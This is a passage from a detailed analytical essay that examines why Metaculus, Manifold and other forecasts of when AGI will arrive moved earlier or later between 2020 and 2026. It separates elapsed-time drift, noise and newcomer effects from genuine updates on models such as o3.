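| 9 Dec 2022 | 30 Oct 2027 | not known | New Savanna |

### How much of the rise was drift or noise

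No-news drift can explain very little of the median's move from 2032 to 2047. Nobody seems to have kept the quartiles from August 2020, but on 20 April 2022, when the median was again 2032, they were 2026 and 2044. The upper quartile was then a little over twice as far away as the median. If the 2020 curve had the same proportions, its upper quartile was around 2047, the year the median later reached.

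Drift alone could move the median to the old 75th percentile only if the elapsed months had held half of all the probability. They could not have, because the same curve did not reach 50% until 2032. A forecast of this shape would have put about 6% on the fourteen months to October 2021. Removing that 6% moves the median to the old 53rd percentile, which is one or two years later. Drift therefore leaves about thirteen years of the rise unexplained.

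Noise is harder to rule out. When the median is decades away, the logarithm of the time remaining is a better measure of change than years. In 2025 and 2026, the strong question typically moved by about 3% of the time remaining in a week. If moves persist, the typical change grows with the square root of time, reaching about 23% over fourteen months. The weak question's time remaining rose from about 12 years to more than 25, roughly three times that change on the log scale. But the 23% is based on a question with 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters, and the weak question had fewer than 300 until April 2022. Colbourn also measured from the lowest point to the highest, which exaggerates the rise.

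The later dates lasted. In spring 2022, some five months after the peak, the median was still in October 2042, so about two thirds of the rise remained. Astral Codex Ten put the median in the 2040s for the "past year or so", which suggests that most of the climb from the November 2020 figure of 2032 took only a few months, and that the median then stayed high for about a year.

The median could have moved later without anyone changing their mind. The number of forecasters grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 284 two years later, and the newcomers may have given later dates. People raised the possibility that newcomers explained the fall in April 2022, but it applies at least as well to the rise, when the pool may have grown several times over.

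We also have no reasons for the rise that were stated at the time, so we can't check whether later evidence supported them. In hindsight, Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had moved later because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, but a year or so of silence from one company would have been weak evidence for adding thirteen years. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a forum post from spring 2023, remembered 2021 differently, as a year of important research showing that larger models kept improving.

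### The papers credited with the fall

Leong expected that recent papers explained the fall and linked to four, taken from an anonymous LessWrong post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). Its author gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. On 10 April the author retracted the call for an alarm as "rash and ill-conceived" but stood by the probability.

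The retracted version has only three links. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) preserves an earlier version with the fourth, to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The others lead to Google's language model PaLM and to posts by two researchers. Those posts most likely announced Socratic Models, which connects several AI models through language, and SayCan, which uses a language model to direct a robot. Astral Codex Ten credits a slightly different set: DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, a study that found developers could train better models with the same computing power.

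Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found the size of the reaction odd. The median had gone from about 20 years away to about 10, yet he could think of four or five developments in the past decade that had been just as exciting. If each had justified halving the time remaining, together they would have cut it by a factor of 16 to 32. Forecasters who had expected such results to keep coming should have moved much less when more arrived. The fall makes more sense if forecasters had expected progress to slow, and the medians in the 2040s suggest that many of them had.

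Alexander also suspected an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had just published a very pessimistic post. Alexander thought the post said little new about timelines but had hit readers harder emotionally. He didn't know whether that kind of emotional effect moves forecasts.

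Part of the decline came before all of this, as the weak median moved from 2047 to October 2042 between October 2021 and spring 2022. The strong forecast may have changed direction at about the same time. A commenter on the spring 2023 post saw in a chart that the strong forecast drifted later through 2021 and reversed around December, and asked what could have happened then, since Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 all came later. Another commenter pointed to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, but thought the series was too noisy to date the reversal to a particular month. That seems right, because some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made in late 2021.

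### Did old forecasters change their minds, or did new ones arrive?

Basil Halperin raised the possibility of a composition effect in a comment on Leong's post the day it appeared. A few hours later he added a "crude metric" showing that the number of forecasters had risen 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. The user AllAmericanBreakfast counted about 60 new forecasters in the previous few days and suggested that the papers, the alarm on LessWrong and Alexander's readership had brought a lot of attention to the question. AllAmericanBreakfast said there was no way to tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the research or had panicked and followed the crowd.

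Recency weighting gave the 70 newcomers among the 354 forecasters far more influence than their share of the group. If all 70 forecast after everyone else, they carried about 87% of the weight. They then needed to give AGI only about a 52% chance of arriving by 2036, on average, to bring the pooled median to 2036, assuming the existing forecasters still gave it 40%. If an equal number of existing forecasters also updated that month but stayed at 40%, the newcomers' share of the weight would have been about half, and they would have needed to average 60%. Either way, the newcomers could have caused the whole fall without any existing forecaster changing their forecast.

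The timing counts somewhat against that explanation. By about 9 April, when the question had 298 forecasters, the median had already moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week, with nearly 18 new or updated forecasts. At most 14 of those came from people who had joined in the past month, so at least a few earlier forecasters were active before the main influx. But the newest 18 forecasts carried about 43% of the weight, so a few newcomers among them could still have caused most of the shift.

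Halperin's own reply was that new arrivals and changes of mind are both informative, and equally so in a market with real money. A trader who joins such a market because they think the price is wrong has to risk money against people who disagree and can trade back. On Metaculus, a newcomer stakes only reputation points on a question that may stay open for decades. AllAmericanBreakfast also pointed to the lack of financial incentives, and added that a forecast on such a charged subject can signal group membership. An influx of forecasters to Metaculus therefore carries some information, but less than an influx of traders to a real-money market would.

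The median kept moving earlier, to January 2029 by 19 June and October 2027 by 9 December, which is better evidence that the fall wasn't temporary. Experienced forecasters expected a date not much later than the crowd's. A side question opened in July 2020, Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), resolved to June 2030, and the weak median two days later was March 2029. The side question was opened before the strong one, so it almost certainly refers to the weak question. When it closed on 26 April, its 81 forecasters expected an answer of May 2035, with a lower quartile of May 2031. Either they thought much of the April fall would reverse, or many of them hadn't updated their forecasts.

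One older forecaster, David Johnston, described his own path in a comment on an essay by Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He said that his date was 2034 when the community's was 2042. In May he moved it to 2026 because Gato, a DeepMind model, handled both language and games in a single system, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities. His reason has more to do with the wording of the weak question than with progress toward human-level AI.

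Individual forecasts with dates would settle the dispute. Let $o_0$ and $o_1$ be the older forecasters' pooled probability of AGI by 2036 before and after the fall, $n$ the newcomers' probability, and $w_O$ and $w_N$ the two groups' shares of the weight afterwards. The change in the pooled probability is

$$P_1-P_0 = w_O\,(o_1-o_0) + w_N\,(n-o_0).$$

The first term is the contribution of the older forecasters and the second is the composition effect. Even $o_1-o_0$ can partly reflect a change in weighting, because older users who return gain weight over those who stay away, so a fixed panel of returning users would be safer. A large first term would not prove that the papers persuaded people independently, since Johnston, for one, said he deferred somewhat to the community.

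### The strong question fell too

According to The Decoder, the strong median was mid-2057 when the weak median was still October 2042, before the April fall. By 20 April the strong median was 2045, with quartiles of 2032 and 2067. This twelve-year fall was larger than the weak median's in years but smaller in proportion. The time remaining shrank by about a third, from 35 years to 23, while on the weak question it halved. Most of the strong criteria had nothing to do with Atari games, so a reason like Johnston's can't explain everything that happened in April. However, the two questions probably drew many of the same newcomers, which limits how far one confirms the other. The strong median also did not move later over the period as a whole. It was roughly 50 years away at some point in 2020, so 2057 was earlier than where it had started, despite the drift later in 2021.

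Yudkowsky thought the spring updates were foreseeable. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes his complaint about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and objects that he had published no dated probabilities of his own to compare with theirs. A commenter in the same discussion predicted volatility, giving an 80% chance that the strong median would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both moves soon happened. The strong median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and 2040 at the end of October.

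That seven-year lengthening took about two months and raised the time remaining by half. Because the swing was hand-picked, it overstates the usual noise. Still, if moves even half that size were common in a pool this small, the weak question's rise to 2047 was less than one and a half times the typical change over fourteen months.

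## 2023 to February 2025: the lengthening before o3 and the rebound around it

After the swings of 2022, both medians moved much earlier. In spring 2023 The Decoder reported a weak median of January 2026, with 747 forecasters, and a strong median of October 2031. The calculations below assume the article was published on 1 May, since it mentions Microsoft researchers' claim that March to have glimpsed AGI in GPT-4, and a repost is dated 18 July. The earliest median on record for either question is 18 October 2025, from Manifold's weak AGI market.

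According to the question-and-answer page *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, by June 2024 the weak median was in 2027 and the strong one in 2031, and both forecasts had been getting shorter over time. That was true of the period since 2020, but in the year before June 2024 the weak median had moved at least eleven months later.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* attributes this shift to OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December.

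| Date of reading | Weak median | Strong median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| Jun 2024 | 2027 | 2031 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 12 Nov 2027 | not known | Metaculus |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 | 31 Jul 2032 | Metaculus |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | not known | 29 Nov 2031 | Metaculus |
| 22 Dec 2024 | not known | 1 Jan 2032 | Metaculus |
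| Start of 2025 | not known | Jul 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| Early 2025 | not known | mid-2030 | – |
| Probably 28 Jan 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | not known | Metaculus |
| 22 Feb 2025 | not known | 4 Apr 2030 | Metaculus |
| Probably 2 Mar 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | not known | Metaculus |

The three readings from October to December 2024 have no reliable dates, but the page layout narrows the range. Metaculus launched a rewritten site that autumn and kept adjusting it. An 8 October copy of another Metaculus question, *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, shows only the median, but by 22 December the site also showed the quartiles. All three readings come from pages with the October layout, so they almost certainly predate o3. Their order is uncertain, except that the copy of the weak-AGI question with 1,516 forecasters should precede the one with 1,523.

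### The 2024 lengthening was mostly elapsed time

The weak median moved 22 months later between spring 2023 and autumn 2024, from January 2026 to November 2027. About 18 months passed over that period, so the time remaining grew only from 2.7 years to about 3. If forecasters had given AGI the same chance of arriving each year, the passage of time alone would have moved the median to July 2027.

The median drifts faster under a more realistic curve. In autumn 2024 the lower quartile was a little over a third as far away as the median, and the upper quartile was about two and a half times as far. A curve with those proportions in spring 2023 would have had roughly a third of its probability in the next 18 months. Removing that third moves the median to about the old 67th percentile, which falls in spring 2028.

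The actual median of November 2027 lies between these two estimates. Elapsed time alone can therefore explain the lengthening, so the lengthening fails the first test of a real change of belief. The second estimate is rough because no record of the spring 2023 quartiles remains. But even at the slower of the two rates, with the median moving one month later for each month that passed, only four months of the lengthening are left to explain.

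The forecast date on the strong question moved only from October 2031 to 1 January 2032 in about 20 months. It would have moved to mid-2033 if forecasters had kept expecting the same wait, so they seem to have become more optimistic by about a year and a half. This is only suggestive, because the typical change over 20 months is nearly two years if moves in the forecast persist. If moves cancel each other out, the typical change is seven months, and the shift looks more substantial. Neither assumption supports the idea that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AGI by the end of 2024.

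The median forecast for weak AGI was in 2027 by June 2024 and remained there until at least October, so the lengthening lasted at least four months and perhaps more than a year. That doesn't show that forecasters changed their beliefs, because drift also lasts until other news reverses it.

Individual forecasts can't settle whether anyone became more pessimistic. For most people, the June 2024 page lists only one forecast, from 2022 or 2023. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who built a well-known model of AI timelines, is an exception. Her median for transformative AI (roughly, AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution) went from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022 and 2036 in 2023, but those forecasts stop before most of the lengthening.

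### The reasons people gave

Forecasts may have moved later because larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. In hindsight, 80,000 Hours says that developers greatly increased the computing power used to train models to predict the next word, which worked very well until the returns diminished. But press reports of disappointing results from the largest runs came mainly in November 2024. At least half of the weak median's 22-month move had already happened by June, so those reports can't explain most of the move.

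Later evidence also gives little support to the idea that AI progress as a whole was slowing. The research group Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capabilities, and 80,000 Hours reports that the best score on it rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. There are few data points for 2022 and 2023, so a straight line might fit nearly as well, and much of the speed-up probably came from having models reason for longer before answering. Forecasters who expected smaller returns from training on more text could have been right about that but wrong to conclude that progress would slow, because developers found something else to scale up.

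Traders on Manifold raised a more mundane problem that applies only to the weak question. One bet that every current language model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. Another thought that systems had met all the criteria except the Turing test and unification, and someone replied that *Montezuma's Revenge* remained unsolved to the required standard. Doubts like these could push the weak median later without affecting the strong one, which is the pattern in the table. But the comments are undated, and drift alone explains the same pattern.

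### No visible effect of o1

The copies from October to December don't show earlier medians than the June readings, so there is no sign that o1 quickly shortened forecasts. The weak median was in late 2027, compared with some point in 2027 in June. The strong median was either November 2031 or July 2032, depending on the day, compared with 2031 in June.

There are no readings from July to September, so both medians could have moved later over the summer and come partway back after o1. o1 could also explain part of the eight-month gap between the two strong readings, if the July 2032 reading came first. But a gap of that size is close to the question's typical change and could equally have gone the other way.

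Perhaps a single reasoning model was weak evidence about future progress, because it showed that the method worked but not how far OpenAI could push it. A much stronger model three months later was also evidence about the pace of improvement. The medians fit that explanation, though they don't show that forecasters reasoned this way.

### How quickly o3 moved the medians

The weak question's median of December 2026, listed above under 21 December 2024, seems to show a sharp response to o3. If that listing date were right, the median could have moved about eleven months earlier within a day of the announcement.

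That December date is almost certainly wrong. The archive also dates the same copy, which shows 1,554 forecasters, to 28 January 2025. The copy has a "CDF" button, which displays the cumulative probability. That button is missing from the strong question's copy of 22 December and from a 30 December copy of another Metaculus question, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, but it appears on the strong question's copy of 22 February. This pattern fits only the January date. The archive gives two dates for the weak question's copy with 1,581 forecasters, 30 December and 2 March, and the button again supports the later one.

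Using the January date, the weak median moved ten months earlier, from 21 October 2027 to 11 December 2026, over five to 16 weeks. The starting copy could be from as early as October, so some of that move may have come before o3.

On 22 December, two days after the o3 announcement, the median for the strong question was 1 January 2032, slightly later than the 29 November 2031 on the undated copy from that autumn. Forecasters had barely begun to respond, or their responses cancelled out. If the rebound is measured from the July 2032 median instead, the forecast moved 28 months earlier, but the first seven months of that shift came before o3 or within two days of it.

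The large move came afterwards. 80,000 Hours puts the strong median at July 2031 at the start of 2025, another reading from early that year has it in mid-2030, and on 22 February it was 4 April 2030. The median moved 21 months earlier in about nine weeks. The typical change over nine weeks is about seven months, whether moves persist or cancel, so this one was about three times as large. Drift was also pushing the date later by perhaps two months over the same period. The 22 February figure comes from a copy that happens to survive, so it wasn't picked for being low.

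Opinion changed less than the 21-month move suggests. On the 22 December curve, AGI already had a little over a 40% chance of arriving by April 2030, so the pooled probability for that date rose by eight or nine points. For the weak question, the chance on the autumn curve was about 40% by 11 December 2026, so the ten-month move there reflects a similar rise.

### Whether o3 was the cause

o3 gave forecasters a good reason to update. Willison (2024) quotes the reaction of François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. Models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on it. o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

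Neither Metaculus question mentions ARC puzzles, though. Forecasters who moved their dates must have treated o3 mainly as evidence about the general pace of progress, or expected better reasoning to help with the remaining criteria. That is reasonable, but a result on one of the criteria would have been more direct evidence. The higher score also gave reason for caution, because it took 172 times the computing power to gain only 12 percentage points.

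How much o3 should have changed someone's forecast depended on what they had expected. One forum commenter said their AGI timelines had barely changed because they had already allowed for such a result after rumours about Q*, an earlier OpenAI project. Another thought o3 made it likely that companies would fund training systems costing $100–200 billion, which would bring AGI several years earlier in scenarios where a lack of money would otherwise have stalled progress for years. The funding argument doesn't require reasoning models to be close to AGI themselves.

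The best direct evidence for an effect comes from outside Metaculus. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports on a survey about how well AI would perform on various benchmarks in 2025. The survey was still open when OpenAI announced o3, and forecasts submitted afterwards were generally more bullish. This too could be a composition effect, and the questions covered only one year. Still, the shift is in the expected direction, and its timing is much clearer than on Metaculus.

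Some of that short-term optimism held up. The forecasters expected that in 2025 AI would close most of the gap to the best human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also given these tasks to human experts. According to AI Digest, by May OpenAI's o4-mini had beaten the median expert, averaged across five tasks, with a total time budget of 32 hours. Beating a typical expert on such tasks is weak evidence about whether April 2030 was a good median for AGI.

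The forecast on the strong question fell gradually, so the effect of o3 is hard to separate from that of other news. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company knew how to build AGI. Around the same time, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders know the most about upcoming models but also have an incentive to generate hype. Their statements may have been partly a response to reasoning models, in which case any effect they had on the forecast was partly an indirect effect of o3.

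The slow response is only weak evidence against o3 as the cause of the fall. Many Metaculus users revise their forecasts only when they happen to return to a question, and Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to underreact to strong signals. But we would also expect a gradual fall if several smaller pieces of news had caused it, and we would need weekly readings from December to February to distinguish the two explanations.

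Newcomers could account for the whole move on the strong question. The number of forecasters rose by 62 between 22 December and 22 February, from 1,437 to 1,499. If all 62 forecast after everyone else and every old forecast still stood, they carried about 56% of the weight. Their average probability of AGI by April 2030 would then have needed to be about 57%, while everyone else's stayed a little above 40%. This explanation is less plausible for the weak question. The 31 people who joined between the copies with 1,523 and 1,554 forecasters carried at most a third of the weight, and would have had to give an average of about 70% for a date the others gave 40%. At least some existing forecasters probably changed their minds.

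By 2 March 2025 the weak median had returned to October 2026, reversing 13 months of the 22-month delay since spring 2023. The date was still nine months later than in spring 2023, but the event was now 19 months away, down from 32.

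## 2025: the prediction platforms move later

On 22 February 2025 the median of the strong question was 4 April 2030. By late January 2026 it had moved 43 months later, to November 2033. No other lengthening since 2020 has so many dated readings. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded on 29 January 2026, Wiblin (2026) calls this a 2.5-year extension. He counts from the start of 2025, when the median was July 2031, and rounds up from 28 months. His starting median is 15 months later than the February one because the median was still falling after o3 in the first weeks of 2025.

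Wiblin's figure compares one January with the next. The 43-month figure is measured from the lowest reading on record to the highest since 2023, so it exaggerates the move.

### How much of it was elapsed time

The February 2025 forecast put 25% of its probability before 10 October 2026, less than 20 months away. The next 25% covered three and a half years, and the 25% after that covered eight. A forecast with this shape moves later quickly as time passes without AGI.

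The no-news median for 29 January 2026 takes three steps:

1. Spread the first 25% evenly over the 595 days from 22 February 2025 to 10 October 2026. By 29 January, 341 of those days had passed, and they held 14.3% of the probability.
2. Add half of that to 50%. The new median is the date that used to be at percentile 57.2.
3. Find that date between the old median (April 2030) and the old upper quartile (April 2038). Spreading the probability evenly over those eight years gives July 2032. That is probably too late, because the probability per year usually declines after the median. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the time since February 2025 allows for this and gives November 2031.

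The middle of that range is March 2032. Drift therefore explains 19 to 27 of the 43 months, or roughly half, and leaves 16 to 24 months for news, noise and new forecasters. The table repeats the calculation for the other readings, starting each time from Metaculus' February 2025 quartiles. The December median comes from the rules of a Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, whose creator recorded the Metaculus AGI estimate on Christmas Eve. He didn't name the question, but only the strong AGI question had an estimate close to the one he recorded.

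| Date of reading | Published median | No-news median | Months left to explain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Aug 2025 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2030 – May 2031 | 14 to 19 | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Jun 2033 | May – Dec 2031 | 18 to 25 | Metaculus |
| 24 Dec 2025 | May 2033 | Aug 2031 – Apr 2032 | 13 to 21 | Manifold |
| Late Jan 2026 | Nov 2033 | Nov 2031 – Jul 2032 | 16 to 24 | Wiblin |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Apr 2033 | Dec 2031 – Oct 2032 | 6 to 16 | Longterm Wiki |
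| 15 Mar 2026 | Sep 2032 | Feb – Nov 2032 | −2 to 7 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Jun 2026 | Feb 2033 | Aug 2032 – Jul 2033 | −5 to 6 | Metaculus |
| Jul 2026 | Oct 2032 | Oct 2032 – Sep 2033 | −11 to 0 | – |

The part of the shift that drift can't explain had appeared by August 2025, lasted at least until late February 2026, and was gone by July. The July 2026 median was two and a half years later than the February 2025 median, and elapsed time alone accounts for all of that difference.

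The calculation probably overstates the drift somewhat. If five of the first 25 percentage points were on dates before February 2025, drift by January 2026 would be three to five months smaller. Forecasts that nobody had revised since February would also make the published median drift less. With both corrections, news would account for more of the lengthening.

The rest of the curve also moved later. By 30 October 2025 the lower quartile was October 2028, although drift alone would have brought it only to the second half of 2027. The upper quartile went from April 2038 to June 2045, and drift explains perhaps two of those seven years. In February the forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by April 2030. Drift alone would have cut that to 44% by the end of October, but the October curve implies about 33 to 36%. This further drop of roughly ten percentage points accounts for most of the year and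 a half or more of the median's move that drift doesn't explain.

Most of the move toward later dates came earlier than is usually described. The median had already moved 27 months by 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, so disappointment with that model can explain little of that shift. Wiblin places the swing in the second half of 2025, but a Manifold trader remarked in about March that the Metaculus forecast was still 2030, which puts the first part of the climb between spring and early August. The reasons forecasters gave, such as that reasoning models hadn't got much better at tasks messier than maths and coding, would have to have persuaded people by then.

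### Compared with December 2024

A comparison that starts in February 2025 starts near the bottom of the fall that followed o3. The 22 December 2024 copy of the strong question is a more neutral baseline because it barely reflects o3. Its median was 1 January 2032, and its quartiles were July 2027 and April 2043. A slightly older, undated copy from Metaculus has nearly the same curve, so the December reading wasn't an outlier.

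Applying the same three steps to the December 2024 curve gives a no-news median between June 2033 and March 2034 for 24 December 2025. The published median on that date was May 2033. It had moved 16 months later over the year, slightly less than the passage of time alone would have moved it. For late January 2026, the no-news range is August 2033 to May 2034, which includes the published median of November 2033.

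Wiblin says that forecasts ended up even later than they had been before reasoning models. The dates did, since the strong median was between November 2031 and July 2032 in the autumn of 2024 and well into 2033 a year later. But forecasters who had updated only on the fact that AGI hadn't arrived would have ended up with about the same date. The simplest reading of the numbers is that o3 made forecasters more optimistic for a few months and that the extra optimism then disappeared, and they don't show any new pessimism.

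This reading depends on treating the net change over the year as more meaningful than the path in between. Someone who took the February median as a considered judgement of the best evidence then available would say that forecasters learned something discouraging between March and October.

### The weak question hardly moved

The weak median also moved later, from 11 December 2026 in Metaculus' copy from late January 2025 to August 2028 as of July 2026. It moved 20 months later over a period of almost 18 months. The table gives the time remaining on both questions, in years.

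| Period | Strong question | Weak question |
|---|---|---|
| Jan – Mar 2025 | 5.1 | 1.9, then 1.6 |
| Jul – Aug 2025 | 6.9 | 1.8, then 1.6 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Jan – Feb 2026 | 7.8, then 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Jul 2026 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

The median forecast put weak AGI about two years away throughout. This was still true on 5 April 2026, when the median was 11 April 2028, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. Exactly this pattern would appear if there were no news and the forecast date moved one month later each month.

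The January 2025 curve implies even more drift than that. By July 2026, dates that had held about 42% of its probability had passed. Removing that probability would move the median to the old 71st percentile, in early 2029. The published median was about half a year earlier than that. Some of the 42% must have been on dates already past in January 2025, so the gap isn't good evidence that forecasters became more optimistic. But the passage of time is enough to explain the median's whole move later, without any increase in pessimism.

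The strong question's time remaining, by contrast, rose by more than half, and the gap between the two medians grew from three and a half years in early 2025 to more than five and a half at the end of October. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI in general, the weak median should also have moved later by more than drift alone would explain. Perhaps they became more pessimistic only about tasks that the strong question alone requires, such as assembling a model car. Or they may keep expecting someone to run the Atari test in a couple of years, in which case the weak median is a poor measure of AI progress.

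### Noise and newcomers

Over the 49 weeks from February 2025 to late January 2026, the strong median would typically change by about 17 months if its moves persist and by about seven if they cancel. Drift leaves 16 to 24 months of the lengthening unexplained, which is an ordinary change if moves persist and about two to three and a half times the usual size if they cancel. The lengthening therefore passes the threshold of twice the typical change only if moves cancel, when the threshold is 14 months rather than 35. Without daily data, we can't tell whether they do.

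The November 2033 peak was probably largely noise. The median was June 2033 at the end of October and May 2033 on 24 December. It then rose six months in about five weeks and fell seven months in roughly the next four. *Futures of Intelligence*, a report on AI published in February 2026, gives July 2033. About mid-2033 describes the period from October to February better than the January reading does, and using it reduces the lengthening from 43 months to 39.

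The shift mostly persisted. Drift could not explain 18 to 25 months of it at the end of October, and 16 to 24 months three months later. Late October was used because a copy survives from that date, not because the shift peaked then.

The composition effect is a more serious worry. Between 22 February and 9 August 2025, the number of forecasters on the strong question rose by 242, from 1,499 to 1,741. These newcomers would have carried about 95% of the weight if they had all forecast after everyone else, but many older users surely updated too. If one older user updated for each newcomer, in no particular order, the newcomers would have carried about half the weight. Without any news, the older forecasters would have put the chance of AGI by April 2030 at about 46% in August, while the published curve implies about 38%. Newcomers with half the weight could have produced that difference by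 averaging 29%, which is an ordinary forecast.

So the whole unexplained move up to August could have happened without any February forecaster choosing a later date. But if people who join an AGI question are mostly excited by AI, as 80,000 Hours suspects of Metaculus users generally, newcomers should have pulled the median earlier. Many people were excited by AI in the spring of 2025, partly because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. The scenario may also have attracted sceptics who wanted to register their disagreement.

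### What the markets did

Manifold's biggest AGI market, *AGI When?*, moved in the same direction as the strong question. About 1,100 people have traded in it, and it resolves to the year an AI passes a long adversarial Turing test. Its headline numbers are listed below. The only record of the two early figures is in traders' comments.

| Date of reading | Expected year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probably autumn 2024 | 2032 | Manifold |
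| About Feb 2025 | 2027, then 2029 | Manifold (comment) |
| About Mar 2025 | 2030 | Manifold (comment) |
| 8 Apr 2025 | 2031 | Manifold |
| 18 May 2025 | 2034 | Manifold |
| Between May 2025 and Feb 2026 | 2046 | Manifold |
| 7 Mar 2026 | 2036 | Manifold |
| 7 Mar 2026 (second copy) | 2038 | Manifold |

Like Metaculus's forecast, Manifold's was at its earliest around the start of 2025 and moved later from spring onward. Manifold's low seems to have come first, since a trader was already asking why its forecast had jumped from 2027 to 2029 before Metaculus's reached April 2030.

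The sizes of these moves mean very little, however. The headline date is a mean, and the last option covers 2049 and every year after it. Moving 15 percentage points from 2029 to that option adds three years to the mean. When the page showed 2031, one trader added up the prices and found a 62% chance of a date before 2030, so the median was 2029 or earlier. The largest securely dated move in the table, a three-year jump between April and May, came while total trading rose by roughly 1%, from about 970,000 to 980,000 units of play money. In an older comment, a user complains that a single player can swing the number if nobody is waiting to push it back, and that the price for 2043 was three times that of either neighboring year.

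The 2046 reading supports the same point. The saved copy of the page is dated May 2026, but it lacks comments that were there by March, so it must be older. The expected year was probably 2046 at some point in the second half of 2025, a decade later than it was in March 2026. No plausible news about Turing tests could justify a change that large. Traders have also grown doubtful about the criterion, because companies train their models to be honest about being AI, and a model that won't pretend to be human fails the test however capable it is. Those doubts could move the expected year later even if traders' views about AGI stayed the same.

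Manifold's mirror of the Metaculus strong question should match Metaculus better than any other market, but its expected date was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025, with the same 23 traders. The real Metaculus median moved about three years over those eight months. A figure identical to two decimal places suggests that nobody was trading on Manifold's mirror, so the gap isn't evidence that its traders disagreed with Metaculus.

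Manifold also has a series of yes-or-no markets for successive years, which would have given a proper median. But the series' creator had deleted their account by March 2025, and a moderator then asked traders in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* whether the series should adopt the rules of the Turing-test market. Prices from before and after that discussion may therefore refer to different events. The series also had a small audience, with 249 traders in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* in April 2026.

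Prices on the real-money exchanges can't confirm that forecasts moved later either. In mid-December 2025 The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, a similar exchange, implied an 11 to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026. No price for the same contract survives from earlier in 2025, so it is unknown whether the odds had risen or fallen. The only later figures are from April 2026, when Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which appears to show Kalshi's market, listed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027 and 44% before 2030. The 15% is no lower than the December range, though more than a quarter of 2026 had passed, but two readings are too few to establish a trend.

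It's also unclear how many people had bet money on AGI. The traders were interested in nearer events. They bet nearly $10 million on OpenAI's latest model release in one week of December, according to The Information. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that made over $13,000 by betting on the right release date for GPT-5.2.

Only one market with a meaningful number of traders moved later, and its users were watching Metaculus. This is weak evidence that the later forecasts on the strong question reflected a wider change of opinion.

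### No visible response to the late-2025 models

Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Between 30 October and 24 December, the strong question's median moved one month earlier, from June to May 2033.

Drift from the October curve would have moved the forecast two to four months later, to between August and October 2033. The releases could therefore have moved it three to five months earlier, but it typically changes by about seven months over eight weeks. Any effect had vanished by late January, when the published median was November 2033, within the October to December range expected without news. On the weak question, the median moved from October 2027 to February 2028 over about the same period, again roughly a month later for each month that passed.

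The strong median can take weeks to respond to a new model. It had hardly moved two days after o3, but then fell 21 months in nine weeks. By late January, Gemini 3 had been out for about ten weeks and GPT-5.2 for seven, so some effect should have been visible if forecasters had thought these models as informative as o3.

They may have expected models about this good, in which case the releases gave them little reason to change their dates. People may also have needed more time to see what the models could do in practice. Wiblin reports that in January many people thought Claude Opus 4.5, together with Anthropic's tools Claude Code and Claude Cowork, was starting to overcome AI's difficulty with working on its own. The Metaculus median didn't reflect that view yet, but by 15 March it was September 2032, 14 months earlier than in January.

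## 2025: named forecasters move later, and their reasons

People who published several dated medians provide a check on the strong question's move to later dates, because changes in who is forecasting can't affect one person's series. The two best records belong to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025.

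AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects the group's past statements and gives the reasons for most changes. By the group's current definition, an AGI matches or beats the best human specialists on nearly every cognitive task. This definition sets a higher bar for mental work than the Metaculus criteria but, unlike them, doesn't require a robot.

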